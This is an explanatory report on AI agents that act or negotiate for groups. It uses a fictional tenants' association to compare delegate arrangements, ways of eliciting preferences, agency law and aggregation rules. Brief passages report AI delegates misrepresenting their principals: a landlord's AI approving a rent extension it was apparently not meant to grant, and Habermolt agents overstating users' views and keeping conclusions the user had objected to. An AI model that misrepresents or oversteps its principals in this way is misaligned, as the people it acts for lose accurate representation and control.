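# Shared AI Delegates for Groups: Combining Preferences, Representing Minorities and Comparing Costs

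## One AI delegate for a group, or one for each member

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as producing text, and an AI delegate is an agent that decides or negotiates on behalf of people. A group can appoint one shared delegate to act for all its members, or each member can have a personal delegate. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents shared agents that a team builds once and then uses together. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as each person's "faithful representatives", able to negotiate cheaply for them.

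A fictional tenants' association with 100 members wants an AI agent to negotiate a package of improvements with the landlord. Every tenant has scored each of the four possible packages out of 10. The tenants fall into three blocs, and everyone within a bloc gives the same scores. The numbers are simplified to make the arithmetic easy to check.

| Bloc | Tenants | A: repairs | B: lower rent | C: a lift | D: mixed package |
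|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair bloc | 55 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Rent bloc | 30 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Lift bloc | 15 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Each tenant is a principal, a person on whose behalf an agent acts. The numbers are utility scores, which measure how much a principal values an outcome. A ranking keeps only the order of the outcomes, so it would show that all three blocs put D second, but not that a tenant loses four or five points out of ten by getting D instead of a favourite.

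A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. No switch between these four packages is a Pareto improvement, because moving away from A, B or C hurts the bloc that likes it best, and moving away from D hurts two blocs. No delegate, however capable, can find a package among the four that everyone prefers. The choice of arrangement therefore helps determine who has to give something up.

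### Four arrangements

With a shared delegate, the association sets up one agent for all the tenants. The agent collects a profile from each tenant, a stored record of what that tenant wants, and works from a brief, the text or objective that defines what it should pursue and what it may not do. If the goal in the brief is the highest total score, the delegate presses for A, which totals 610 points against 585 for D. If the brief requires every tenant's score to be 5 or above, the delegate presses for D. The tenants' underlying disagreement is therefore about the brief and the aggregation rule behind it, which is the procedure that turns all their preferences into one choice.

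*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the task as a formula. The agent picks the action *a* with the largest weighted sum w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), where Uᵢ is the utility of member *i* and wᵢ is a weight that somebody has fixed beforehand. It may choose only among actions that the group's rules on authority and privacy permit. With equal weights, the agent picks A. If the weight of the 15 lift tenants rises by more than a third and the other weights stay the same, it picks D.

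When each of the 100 tenants has a personal delegate that votes, each delegate holds its tenant's profile and casts one ballot. If each votes for its tenant's favourite, A wins with 55 votes. A paper ballot with full turnout would give the same result, so the delegates are useful when some tenants don't vote. If 30 of the repair tenants miss the meeting, B beats A among those present by 30 votes to 25. If delegates vote for the absent tenants, A wins with 55 votes again.

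Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, examined agents that vote for absent members over long series of decisions by the same electorate. When voters missed rounds, groups were less likely to get their proportional share of wins, some voters went longer without a result they liked, and influence became more unequal. Agents that had learned the absent voters' preferences usually brought these measures back to levels not significantly different from full turnout. Each agent voted on behalf of only one person, whereas in liquid democracy voters can pass their votes to other people, who can pass them on again, so a few people can end up holding many votes.

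Personal delegates can also debate or bargain before a decision is final. Under simple majority rule, the 55 repair delegates have no reason to concede anything. If the association instead requires 60 votes, they need five more, and nobody outside their bloc prefers A to D. D is the likely settlement because it is everyone's second choice, although a bloc that can accept having no deal may hold out for more.

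Real systems combine talking and voting. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user's agent interviews the user, writes an opinion on a given topic and can propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent then ranks all the proposals, and the platform computes a winner from the rankings.

The fourth arrangement uses a few bloc delegates, each acting for members who want similar things. In this example, there are three delegates instead of one or a hundred. The result depends on how their votes are weighted. If each vote is weighted by the number of tenants the delegate represents (55, 30 and 15), the repair delegate can impose A by itself. If each delegate has one vote, D beats each of A, B and C by two votes to one.

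### Delegates and mediators

A delegate acts on people's behalf, whereas a mediator only helps people who are present to agree and leaves the decision to them. The Habermas Machine, which Low and colleagues count among the leading examples of mediators, collects written opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it in response to the participants' criticisms. ChatGPT's group chats, which OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) recommends for planning and making decisions with friends or colleagues, also leave decisions to the participants. A mediator can process far more opinions than a human chair could, but its users must still read, write and come back, which is work that a delegate spares them.

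In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the same AI helping players and acting for them. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI advisor suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own plans, and in a third the player could hand the turn to an AI delegate. People liked the advisor best (44 percent, against 19 percent for the delegate), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's combined gains. The AI's proposals were better than the human ones in all three games, but players with an advisor or coach kept altering or ignoring them.

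That is good evidence for letting an agent act in a bargaining game, but weaker evidence for letting one act for tenants. The game assigned every player's values in advance, so a delegate could not misunderstand what its principal wanted. Each delegate also served only one player, so the result doesn't show how an agent would do with three principals who disagree.

An AI delegate also needs authority to act. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, November 2026) reports the case of Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina who owed $4,000 in rent. The landlord's AI assistant approved a later payment date by email, but days afterwards she received an eviction notice. According to Mack, the leasing office said the AI had granted the extension by mistake. Mack has gone to court. Whatever the court decides, an association whose delegate negotiates with a landlord's agent needs to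 know beforehand that any agreement will bind both sides.

Agency law, the old body of law on acting for others, imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience on an agent and defines when the agent exceeds its authorisation, as *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) recounts. Loyalty is harder to define when 100 principals disagree. A group must also decide how many members it takes to appoint the delegate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for permissions in AI systems, treats a group delegation as valid only if several principals authorise it, for example *n* out of *m*. For the tenants, the choice of *n* determines which blocs can appoint the delegate. If 51 signatures are required, the repair bloc can do so alone. If 60 are required, it needs signatures from outside the bloc, and at 86 or more, signatures from all three blocs are needed.

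An accurate profile of someone's preferences does not amount to their consent. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys acknowledge the worry that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

### Counting the people and the AI systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classified delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order. In single/single delegation, one person relies on one system. In single/multi delegation, one person relies on several systems, as when a landlord uses separate agents for rents and repairs. In multi/single delegation, several people rely on one system, and in multi/multi delegation, several people rely on several systems. Critch and Krueger argued that safety research had concentrated on the single/single case, even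 though outsiders would want a share in any powerful system and its makers would have reason to sell copies.

A shared delegate is multi/single. Personal delegates, whether they vote or bargain, are multi/multi across the whole association and single/single between each tenant and their agent. Bloc delegates are also multi/multi overall, but the link between a bloc and its agent can be single/single or multi/single, because Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single human only if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized". The repair bloc qualifies because its 55 members have identical scores. A real bloc would contain disagreements, so its delegate would face the multi/single problem on a smaller scale.

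It can also be unclear how many AI systems a group is using. Most AI delegates run on a language model, a program that can converse, write and plan because it has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Critch and Krueger treat systems as separate when the parts within each are tightly connected and the systems are only loosely connected to each other. By that test, 100 copies of one model are 100 delegates if each has its own context window, holds one tenant's profile and exchanges only messages with the rest. A single copy that loads all 100 profiles and acts for each tenant in turn is closer to a shared delegate.

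The way companies build language models is poorly suited to multi/single delegation. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual training data contain one role for "the user", and that software typically combines several people's messages under that role, so the model has no built-in record of who asked for what. Current products avoid some of this problem by keeping to work on which a team largely agrees, unlike the choice between repairs and a lift. The shared agents that OpenAI describes compile weekly figures, sort customer feedback and check software requests, and a team can require them to ask permission before a sensitive step such as sending an email.

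### From stated wishes to a signed deal

A shared delegate's work has four stages. The members state what they want, a rule or a model combines their statements into one brief, the delegate acts on it, and the members correct the delegate where it has misread them or they have changed their minds. Low and colleagues use a similar scheme of representation, aggregation and revision. Acting is a separate stage here because Habermolt produces a statement, which the platform can recompute whenever a user edits an opinion, but a signed agreement with a landlord can't be recomputed. Members have to correct the delegate before it signs or wait for the next negotiation. They may never correct it at all. Of 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted opinions, 8 ever revised one. Personal delegates go through the same stages, but they combine the members' preferences openly, by voting or bargaining.

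One measure for comparing the arrangements is representation, or how closely the result follows what the members want. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines this exactly for personal delegates. A delegate represents someone well if the group's procedure leads to results that are, on average, as valuable to the participants as when the person takes part directly. Whether a delegate meets this standard depends on the procedure. An agent that knows which of four packages a tenant likes best but muddles the order of the other three represents the tenant perfectly in a vote on first choices, but poorly in a vote that uses full rankings.

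A shared delegate can't be compared with a single person, and an average can mislead, so representation has to be assessed separately for each bloc. Packages A and D have similar averages, at 6.1 and 5.85 points per tenant, but A gives 30 tenants only 2 points each and 15 tenants none, while D gives every tenant at least 5.

The other quantity is cost, in computation, money and human attention. Improving one tends to worsen the other. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, describes users as trading the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A group makes the same trade, but the members who save effort may not be the ones who get the worse decision.

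### One outcome for everybody, or separate outcomes

Some decisions force one outcome on the whole group. The landlord either builds a lift or doesn't, and the result is the same for the 15 tenants who want it and the 85 who care little about it. If the association must accept one package for the whole building, the highest possible total is 610 points under any arrangement, so giving each of the 100 tenants a personal delegate can only change which package is chosen.

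Other decisions, such as rent, can come out differently for each member. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant who used AI to prepare a case against a rent increase and won a cut of about $279 a month from a tribunal, without needing his neighbours to agree. If the landlord in the example refuses to build a lift but offers each flat either repairs or lower rent, the repair bloc takes repairs and everyone else takes lower rent. This gives the group 880 points, 270 more than it would get from a shared delegate that insists on one package for all.

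The loss comes from negotiating the same package for every tenant, which a shared delegate doesn't have to do. The association could instruct it to negotiate a menu of terms from which each tenant picks. The landlord's budget still covers all the flats, so a generous rent cut for some tenants may leave less for others' repairs. But if terms can differ between tenants and the association forgets to ask for separate ones, its members bear a loss that could have been reduced.

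Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested personal delegates in a setting where people's outcomes were almost wholly separate. An AI model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent then traded in an office marketplace without consulting them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel trial markets, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, against a median price of $12. People rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker on a seven-point scale. Tenants who each sent their own agent to negotiate rent could end up with the same hidden gap between neighbours, whereas a shared delegate would give them all the same model.

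## How members state their preferences and correct the delegate

A delegate works from its profiles, so any preference the members could not state is missing from every later stage. If the tenants' association asks each tenant only for a favourite package, it receives 55 votes for A, 30 for B, 15 for C and none for D. D then looks like a package nobody wants, although every tenant ranked it second and gave it 5 or 6 points.

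### Six ways to ask

| Form of input | What it captures | What it loses | What it asks of the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Which options are acceptable | Order and strength of preference | A tick or a cross for each option |
| Rankings | The order of the options | The size of the gaps between them | Comparing every option with the others |
| Scores | Order and strength | A common meaning for the numbers | A judgement on a scale |
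| Budget splits | How to divide money among several uses | Whether a partly funded item is any use | Some idea of what things cost |
| Written opinions | Reasons, conditions and unlisted options | Easy comparison between members | Time and confidence in writing |
| Interviews | The same, plus answers to follow-up questions | Independence from the interviewer | A conversation, and trust in whoever keeps the notes |

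Approvals can show support for D, but the result depends on how high a package must score before tenants approve it. If the tenants approve every package they scored 5 or higher, D gets 100 approvals and A gets 55. If they approve only packages they scored 7 or higher, D gets none. Asking tenants "Which packages could you live with?" may therefore produce a different result from asking "Which packages do you like?"

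Rankings avoid that problem, but they become laborious as the options multiply. Four packages involve six pairwise comparisons, while fifteen involve 105.

One problem with scores is that people use numbers differently. Suppose the 55 repair tenants score cautiously and halve all their scores, giving 5 where their neighbours would give 10. Their preferences haven't changed, but A's total falls from 610 to 335 and D now wins with 420. Members can also distort their scores on purpose, which is a separate problem.

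A budget split works well when a group can divide the money freely. If each tenant assigned the landlord's whole budget to a favourite item, the average would be 55 percent for repairs, 30 percent for lower rent and 15 percent for a lift. But if the lift costs 40 percent of the budget, the 15 percent share would not be enough to pay for it.

Only the written and spoken forms let a tenant explain that she wants a lift because her mother can't manage the stairs. A delegate that knows this could ask the landlord for a ground-floor flat instead, which it wouldn't think to do if it knew only that she scored package C at 10.

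Few studies compare these forms directly. The nearest evidence comes from Jarrett and colleagues, who trained language models to comment on a draft statement as a particular person would, and varied what the models were told about that person. The person's earlier opinions and comments on other topics improved the predictions most. Models given only demographic details or agreement scores did much worse, and adding demographic details to the earlier writings barely helped. Part of the advantage of earlier writings may come from style, because the models had to predict text and people's writings show their style as well as their views. A delegate that only has to vote on four packages may need no more than the member's honest score for each.

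### From an interview to a profile

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, proposes that a profile cover preferences, goals and values. One of the tenants might prefer lower rent, aim to stay in the building until the children finish school, and believe that no neighbour should have to move out. If the landlord offers a longer lease instead of a rent cut, a delegate that has recorded only the preference for lower rent will turn down an offer the tenant might have welcomed.

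Habermolt, the public platform on which AI agents write opinions and rank group statements for their users, shows how an interview becomes a profile. Low and colleagues studied it when it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The process has three steps:

1. The agent chats with its user. Its instructions tell it to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and avoid interrogating people.
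2. The agent saves what seems meaningful in a memory, a free-text document that it uses for every topic.
3. When it joins a deliberation, the agent turns the memory into an opinion of two to four sentences.

Users can direct their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them about the topic. Otherwise, the agent checks for open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. Some users connect agents they run themselves, built on other language models.

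The interviewer's influence begins with its choice of questions. In Low and Duys's example of a deliberation on banning social media for children under 15, a parent leans towards a ban after answering a question about children's mental health, but against it after one about whether the state should control what teenagers do online. A tenants' agent could have the same effect by asking about broken heating before next year's rent, or the reverse. The agent also chooses what to save and how to interpret vague answers.

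The writing step can distort a view as well. Habermolt's instructions require the agent to state a clear position in the first sentence and forbid words such as "however". The agent may say that it has no clear position, but it must not present both sides. A recurring complaint from users was that the agent had overstated their views. One user, for instance, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The ban on hedging is a plausible cause, although the study doesn't isolate its effect.

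The model's own habits can also crowd out the user's views. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without a topic interview began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". To measure this repetition more generally, Low and colleagues compared opinions within the same deliberation using cosine similarity. This method represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

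| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 766 | 0.745 |
| Through an agent the user ran elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

The agents that users ran elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike, so the similarity probably doesn't come from the quirks of one model. Opinions from longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike, with a correlation of +0.15 between the length of a profile and the similarity of the resulting opinion to its neighbours.

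These figures support asking people about the decision at hand rather than relying on a general profile, but they are weak evidence about accuracy. People who agree should have similar opinions, and the interview group included only 33 opinions. Users also chose what their agents interviewed them about, so they may have had unusually definite views.

### Judging a delegate by the outcome

A better test of accuracy is the standard of Jarrett and colleagues, by which a delegate should lead to a collective outcome worth as much, on average, as the one the person's own participation would have produced. In simplified notation, a delegate's shortfall is

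R = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

Here ω is the outcome when the people take part themselves and ω′ is the outcome when delegates replace some or all of them. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E averages over chance, and L measures the distance between the two resulting lists of values. The maximum is over all the group procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration, so the shortfall reflects the delegate's worst case. It is zero for a perfect representative.

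Jarrett and colleagues considered a simpler standard, under which the delegate would say exactly what the person would say. They found it too strict, because a delegate can phrase things differently without changing the result, and too loose in practice, because small errors in single remarks can build up over several rounds of discussion.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their delegates using records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The delegates replaced the participants only in the criticism step. The researchers fine-tuned language models for this job (trained existing models further on examples), then tested them on people and questions absent from the training data.

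One participant had agreed with taxing large fortunes but warned that a severe tax would drive wealthy people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model, with 30 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), reproduced both the agreement and the warning. The smaller one, with 1 billion parameters, wrote only that the draft captured the nuances well.

The mediator then received the delegates' criticisms in place of the real ones, either for one member of a group or for all. With the fine-tuned models, the revised statement was worth about as much to the participants as the original, but models without fine-tuning caused significant losses. A separate language model judged how closely the new statements matched the originals. The weakest model came within 13 percent of the best possible result when one member had a delegate, and within 30 percent when all members had one.

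Replacing one person had little effect because the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest, as Jarrett and colleagues observed. If a procedure ignores a lone objector, a delegate that drops the objection produces the same outcome as one that states it faithfully, and both pass the test. An outcome-based test is therefore a poor measure of how well a delegate speaks for members whom the procedure already neglects.

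The experiment has other limits as a guide to real delegation. A model estimated how much each participant would agree with the statements, and the participants themselves weren't asked. Every participant had already written an opinion on the question, so the delegate had only the easier part of the work to do. Jarrett and colleagues also intended their delegates for simulations and said explicitly that they weren't advocating them as substitutes for human accountability. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) lists the study as a 2023 workshop paper, though, so current models would probably do better.

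### Corrections that rarely come

If profiles are imperfect, members need to correct them. Habermolt lets users edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings, as well as any statement it has written. The platform also sends users a weekly email about the action that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Even so, Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion.

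Low and Duys suggest that people don't check their agents when the outcome changes nothing for them. Tenants with rent at stake might be more careful, but Habermolt can't show whether they would. Low and Duys warn that if nobody checks, the agents come to reflect the company that built the underlying model, and the result only looks like participation.

Users who complain don't always get what they want. In 12 recorded exchanges in which users asked their agent to rewrite something, nine ended with a saved revision and three with the user giving up. When one user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point in its rewrite but kept the same conclusion.

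A successful correction usually changes the memory, and so the agent's future opinions, but not its earlier contributions to similar deliberations. The user would have to find and edit each of those. The platform also doesn't record whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. The difference matters to a tenants' association because the case for repeating a vote is stronger if the delegate misread 20 profiles beforehand than if 20 tenants have changed their minds since.

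Profiles can also become incomplete when the options change. When someone proposes a new statement on Habermolt, the platform keeps it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. If the landlord added a fifth package, the same method would put it third for every tenant, including those who would like it best.

With a shared delegate, members also need to see how it used their profiles. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes a system that plans for several people at once and tests it on scenarios with three imaginary users, 60 preferences and schedule entries, and 12 conflicts. A single agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, found only about half of the entries and in the worst scenario resolved about 30 percent of the conflicts. A version that gave the searching and the planning to separate agents did markedly better, but seven of the 12 people who tried it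 still noticed problems such as omissions and inconsistent choices. "Sometimes it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's," one complained. Participants wanted the system to show which rules it had considered and which it had missed. A tenant who sees only the final deal can't tell whether the delegate overlooked her wishes, which would be an error in her profile, or weighed them and decided against her.

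### What the brief must settle

Even 100 perfect profiles of members' preferences don't establish what a delegate is allowed to do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that written instructions may not give the full extent of an agent's authority. The duty of loyalty helps fill the gaps by requiring the agent to act for the principal's benefit when the instructions don't cover a situation. But if a landlord offers to spend some of the repair money on a lift, loyalty to the tenants doesn't determine which of them a shared delegate should favour.

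Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) includes a case about the limits of a general instruction. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, and she trusted him to handle her admission to a nursing home in Nebraska. The forms he signed included an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. On appeal, the court found that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not to give up his mother's right to a trial. By the same reasoning, a delegate told to "get the repairs done" shouldn't assume it may waive the tenants' legal claims in return.

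The tenants' brief could cover four matters besides their preferences:

- **Scope.** The delegate negotiates over packages A to D and the starting date, and nothing else.
- **Limits.** It accepts no package that any bloc scored below 5, and it waives nobody's legal claims.
- **Consultation.** It returns to the members before signing, or if the landlord proposes a package they haven't scored.
- **Changes.** A committee with one tenant from each bloc answers its questions, and any change to the limits needs 60 votes.

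Only D meets the minimum of 5, and the repair tenants can't remove that minimum on their own, so it settles the outcome. Members who argue over preferences but leave the brief to whoever sets up the software may therefore miss the decision that determines the result.

The delegate has to keep consulting the group during the talks. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a channel between agent and principal that stays open for clarifications and results while the agent deals with the other side. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency law may require an agent to ask when instructions are unclear. It adds that designers could make AI agents ask more often by training them to be uncertain about their principal's goals. But each question takes the principal's time, and a shared delegate that put every question to all 100 tenants would lose much of its purpose. Having a committee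 answer instead reduces that burden but gives its members power that the other tenants don't have.

### One agent with several principals in law

The law has long allowed several people to appoint the same agent for a transaction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, recognizes them as coprincipals. It defines an agent as a person, so its rules apply most directly to a human or company that operates the AI delegate.

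An agent must follow all lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal designates. If one tenant tells the delegate to insist on repairs and another tells it to insist on lower rent, it can't obey both. The tenants can avoid this conflict by naming a committee in the brief as the only source of instructions. A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time by notifying the agent, even if they agreed otherwise. The landlord may still be entitled to rely on the agent's apparent authority until it is no longer reasonable to believe that the agent can act for the principal.

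How members give or withdraw instructions depends on whether the tenants are coprincipals or the association itself is the principal. Under the Restatement, an organisation can be a principal if the law that governs it gives it that capacity. If the association is the sole principal, its own rules would determine this. If all 100 tenants are coprincipals, each may have a separate right to withdraw.

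Coprincipals can also share liability. *Article 2002 of the French Civil Code*, as translated by the Petroff Law Firm, makes people who appoint one agent for common business "jointly and severally liable" to that agent. The agent could demand everything it is owed from a single tenant, who would then have to recover the neighbours' shares from them. The rule was already in the code's original 1804 text, which Criminocorpus reproduces in *Le Code civil* (2023).

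The closest parallel to the tenants' negotiation is *The Tax Authority, Inc., et al., v. Jackson Hewitt, Inc.* (2006), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision published by Justia. In that case, 154 franchise owners hired one lawyer to sue the tax preparation company Jackson Hewitt. Each agreed in advance that a weighted majority could approve a settlement for everyone. The majority approved one, but 18 owners still hadn't signed when the case came before the trial court, and one of them appealed.

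The Supreme Court ruled that a lawyer may not obtain clients' advance consent to a majority decision on a joint settlement. Each client must know the terms and agree to them. The court applied the rule only to future cases, so the settlement still bound the owner who had appealed. It also acknowledged the arguments for allowing less than unanimous agreement and referred the question to a commission.

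This ruling concerned lawyers' professional conduct in one state and doesn't prevent associations in general from deciding by majority. But it exposes a weakness in a brief that lets the delegate sign whatever most tenants would prefer. If the deal settles the tenants' individual legal claims, it is safer to show each tenant the final terms and get that tenant's agreement before signing.

### Predicting a preference is not a mandate

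Such formalities still matter when a delegate can accurately predict what each tenant would decide, partly because of the gap between a preference and a mandate. Low and Duys also acknowledge that even a correct forecast of someone's vote adds little legitimacy to a decision and barely spreads power more widely. They recognise that much of the value of deliberation lies in taking part. People refine their views by arguing, and may lose the habit if agents do it for them.

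Low and Duys agree that agents will need new technical and social infrastructure before they can act responsibly for anyone. But they say delegates should serve people who would otherwise be too expensive to include, without replacing those who already participate. They argue that an imperfect representative is better than no voice at all, provided the person it represents can correct it.

That is a good argument for offering people delegates, but it doesn't authorise a delegate to act for someone who never accepted the offer. The American Law Institute defines authority by what the principal has communicated to the agent, so an accurate guess about what the principal wants is not enough. Frank Koricic knew his mother better than a chatbot knows its user after an interview, and he still lacked authority to waive her right to a trial.

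Habermolt's users have given general permission by creating an agent and setting its schedule, but they may be unaware of most of the deliberations it joins. That may be enough to publish an opinion the user can later withdraw. A deal with a landlord is harder to undo, so the tenants have more reason to insist on specific consent. A tenant who has appointed the delegate, read its brief and approved the final terms has given it a mandate, even if it had predicted her preferences badly.

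## Rules that turn many preferences into one objective

Suppose all 100 tenants have appointed a shared delegate and given it honest scores. The delegate still can't act until the association chooses an aggregation rule. Five well-known rules, applied to the same 100 profiles, split between repairs (A) and the mixed package (D).

### Five rules and two winners

Pairwise majority compares the packages two at a time. Package x beats package y when N(x, y) > N(y, x), where N(x, y) is the number of members who prefer x to y. A beats both B and D by 55 votes to 45, and C by 85 to 15, so A wins. Voting theorists call an option that beats all the others a Condorcet winner.

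Sometimes there is no such winner because the majorities form a cycle. Suppose the landlord offered only A, B and C, and 40 tenants ranked them A-B-C, 35 ranked them B-C-A and 25 ranked them C-A-B. A would beat B by 65 to 35, B would beat C by 75 to 25, and C would beat A by 60 to 40. The Schulze method breaks cycles by comparing chains of victories. The strength of a chain is the size of the smallest majority in it, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 65. The only chain from B back to A runs through C and has a strength of 60, so A ranks above B. A also ranks above C, by 65 to 60, so A wins. The original choice between four packages contains no cycle, so the Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner, A.

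The Borda count gives a package one point for every package that a member ranks below it:

Borda(x) = Σᵢ (number of options that member *i* ranks below x)

With four packages, a tenant's first choice earns 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. D is every tenant's second choice and wins with 200 points, 5 more than A.

Other rules use the scores themselves. The sum is the formula of Yang and colleagues, Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(x), and with equal weights it favours A. The highest-minimum rule looks at the lowest score that any member gives a package, minᵢ Uᵢ(x), and picks the package for which this is highest. That is D, which nobody scored below 5. The Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining, multiplies the members' gains from an agreement:

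Nash(x) = Πᵢ (Uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is member *i*'s disagreement point, the score of what that member gets if the talks fail. If dᵢ is zero for everyone, the products for A and C are zero because some tenants gain nothing from them. D's product is larger than B's. The products have dozens of digits, so the table gives their 100th roots.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority (rivals beaten) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
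| Borda count | 195 | 160 | 45 | 200 | D |
| Sum of scores | 610 | 495 | 180 | 585 | A |
| Highest minimum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | D |
| Nash product (100th root) | 0 | 4.05 | 0 | 5.84 | D |

The rules give different results because they measure a switch from A to D differently. Each repair tenant loses 4 points in the switch, while each rent tenant gains 4 and each lift tenant gains 5. Pairwise majority compares the 55 tenants who lose with the 45 who gain. The sum compares the 220 points lost with the 195 gained. The Borda count uses places in each tenant's ranking. The repair and rent tenants rank A and D one place apart, but the lift tenants rank them two places apart, so D's lead among the rent and lift tenants totals 60 points, against A's lead of 55 among the repair tenants. The highest-minimum rule depends only on the lift tenants, whose scores rise from 0 to 5. The Nash product depends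 on proportional changes, so tripling a rent tenant's score from 2 to 6 outweighs cutting a repair tenant's from 10 to 6.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) survey a wider family of rules, generalised utilitarianism, which transforms every score before adding it. If the association adds the square roots of the scores, for instance, high scores count for less and D wins by 242 to 216. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as the Nash product.

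### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known argument for adding scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace it to two papers that applied the then-new mathematics of decisions under risk to whole societies. In Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem, someone must choose for a society without knowing which member they will be. An observer with an equal chance of being any of the 100 tenants would pick A, which has the highest average score.

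The Social Aggregation Theorem does without the observer. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and it makes three assumptions:

1. Each member is an expected-utility maximiser, who values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's own preferences have the same structure.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

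Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(x), plus a constant. The third assumption implies that the group's valuation can depend only on the members' expected utilities. The other two imply that a coin toss between two options must have a value exactly halfway between theirs, both for each member and for the group. Only a linear function of the members' utilities preserves these halfway points, and such a function is a weighted sum.

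The highest-minimum rule breaks the second assumption. A and C both have a minimum of 0, so a group that follows the rule is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between A and C gives the three blocs expected scores of 5, 1.5 and 5. If the group judges the toss by these scores, the minimum is 1.5, so the group prefers the toss to either package for certain. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between two outcomes can't prefer a gamble between them. A defender of the rule can reply that the toss is fairer because it gives both the repair and the lift tenants a chance, and that a group has good reason to care about this even if an individual doesn't. The theorem is therefore convincing only to people who think a group should treat risk as a rational individual would.

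The theorem also does not determine the weights. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) held that the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements, depending on how much people know about the individuals concerned.

### How much one tenant's points are worth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes another economist, Kenneth Arrow, as saying that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. Utilities have no natural unit. If a tenant multiplied all her scores by ten, she would still make the same choice in every lottery, so we can't tell from her choices how her ten points compare with a neighbour's. The option with the highest total depends on the units, which is why cautious scoring by the repair tenants could switch it from A to D.

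The rules require different kinds of comparison between people. The sum requires comparable gains and losses, but not comparable starting levels, because a tenant who adds 3 to all her scores raises every package's total by 3 without changing their order. The highest-minimum rule requires comparable levels because it depends on who is worst off. The Nash product requires neither comparable gains nor comparable levels. If the repair tenants halve their scores and their disagreement points, the product for every package shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. This helps a delegate that can't tell whether two people use a ten-point scale in the same way.

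A group that prefers the sum can set the weights by convention. It could rescale each member's scores so that the worst package gets 0 and the best gets 10, and then A beats D by 583 to 572. It could also give everyone the same total number of points to distribute. Scaling up the lift tenants' scores from a total of 17 to the other tenants' 19 makes A win by 610 to 594. Both conventions apply the same rule to everyone, but neither allows for the possibility that one member has more at stake than another.

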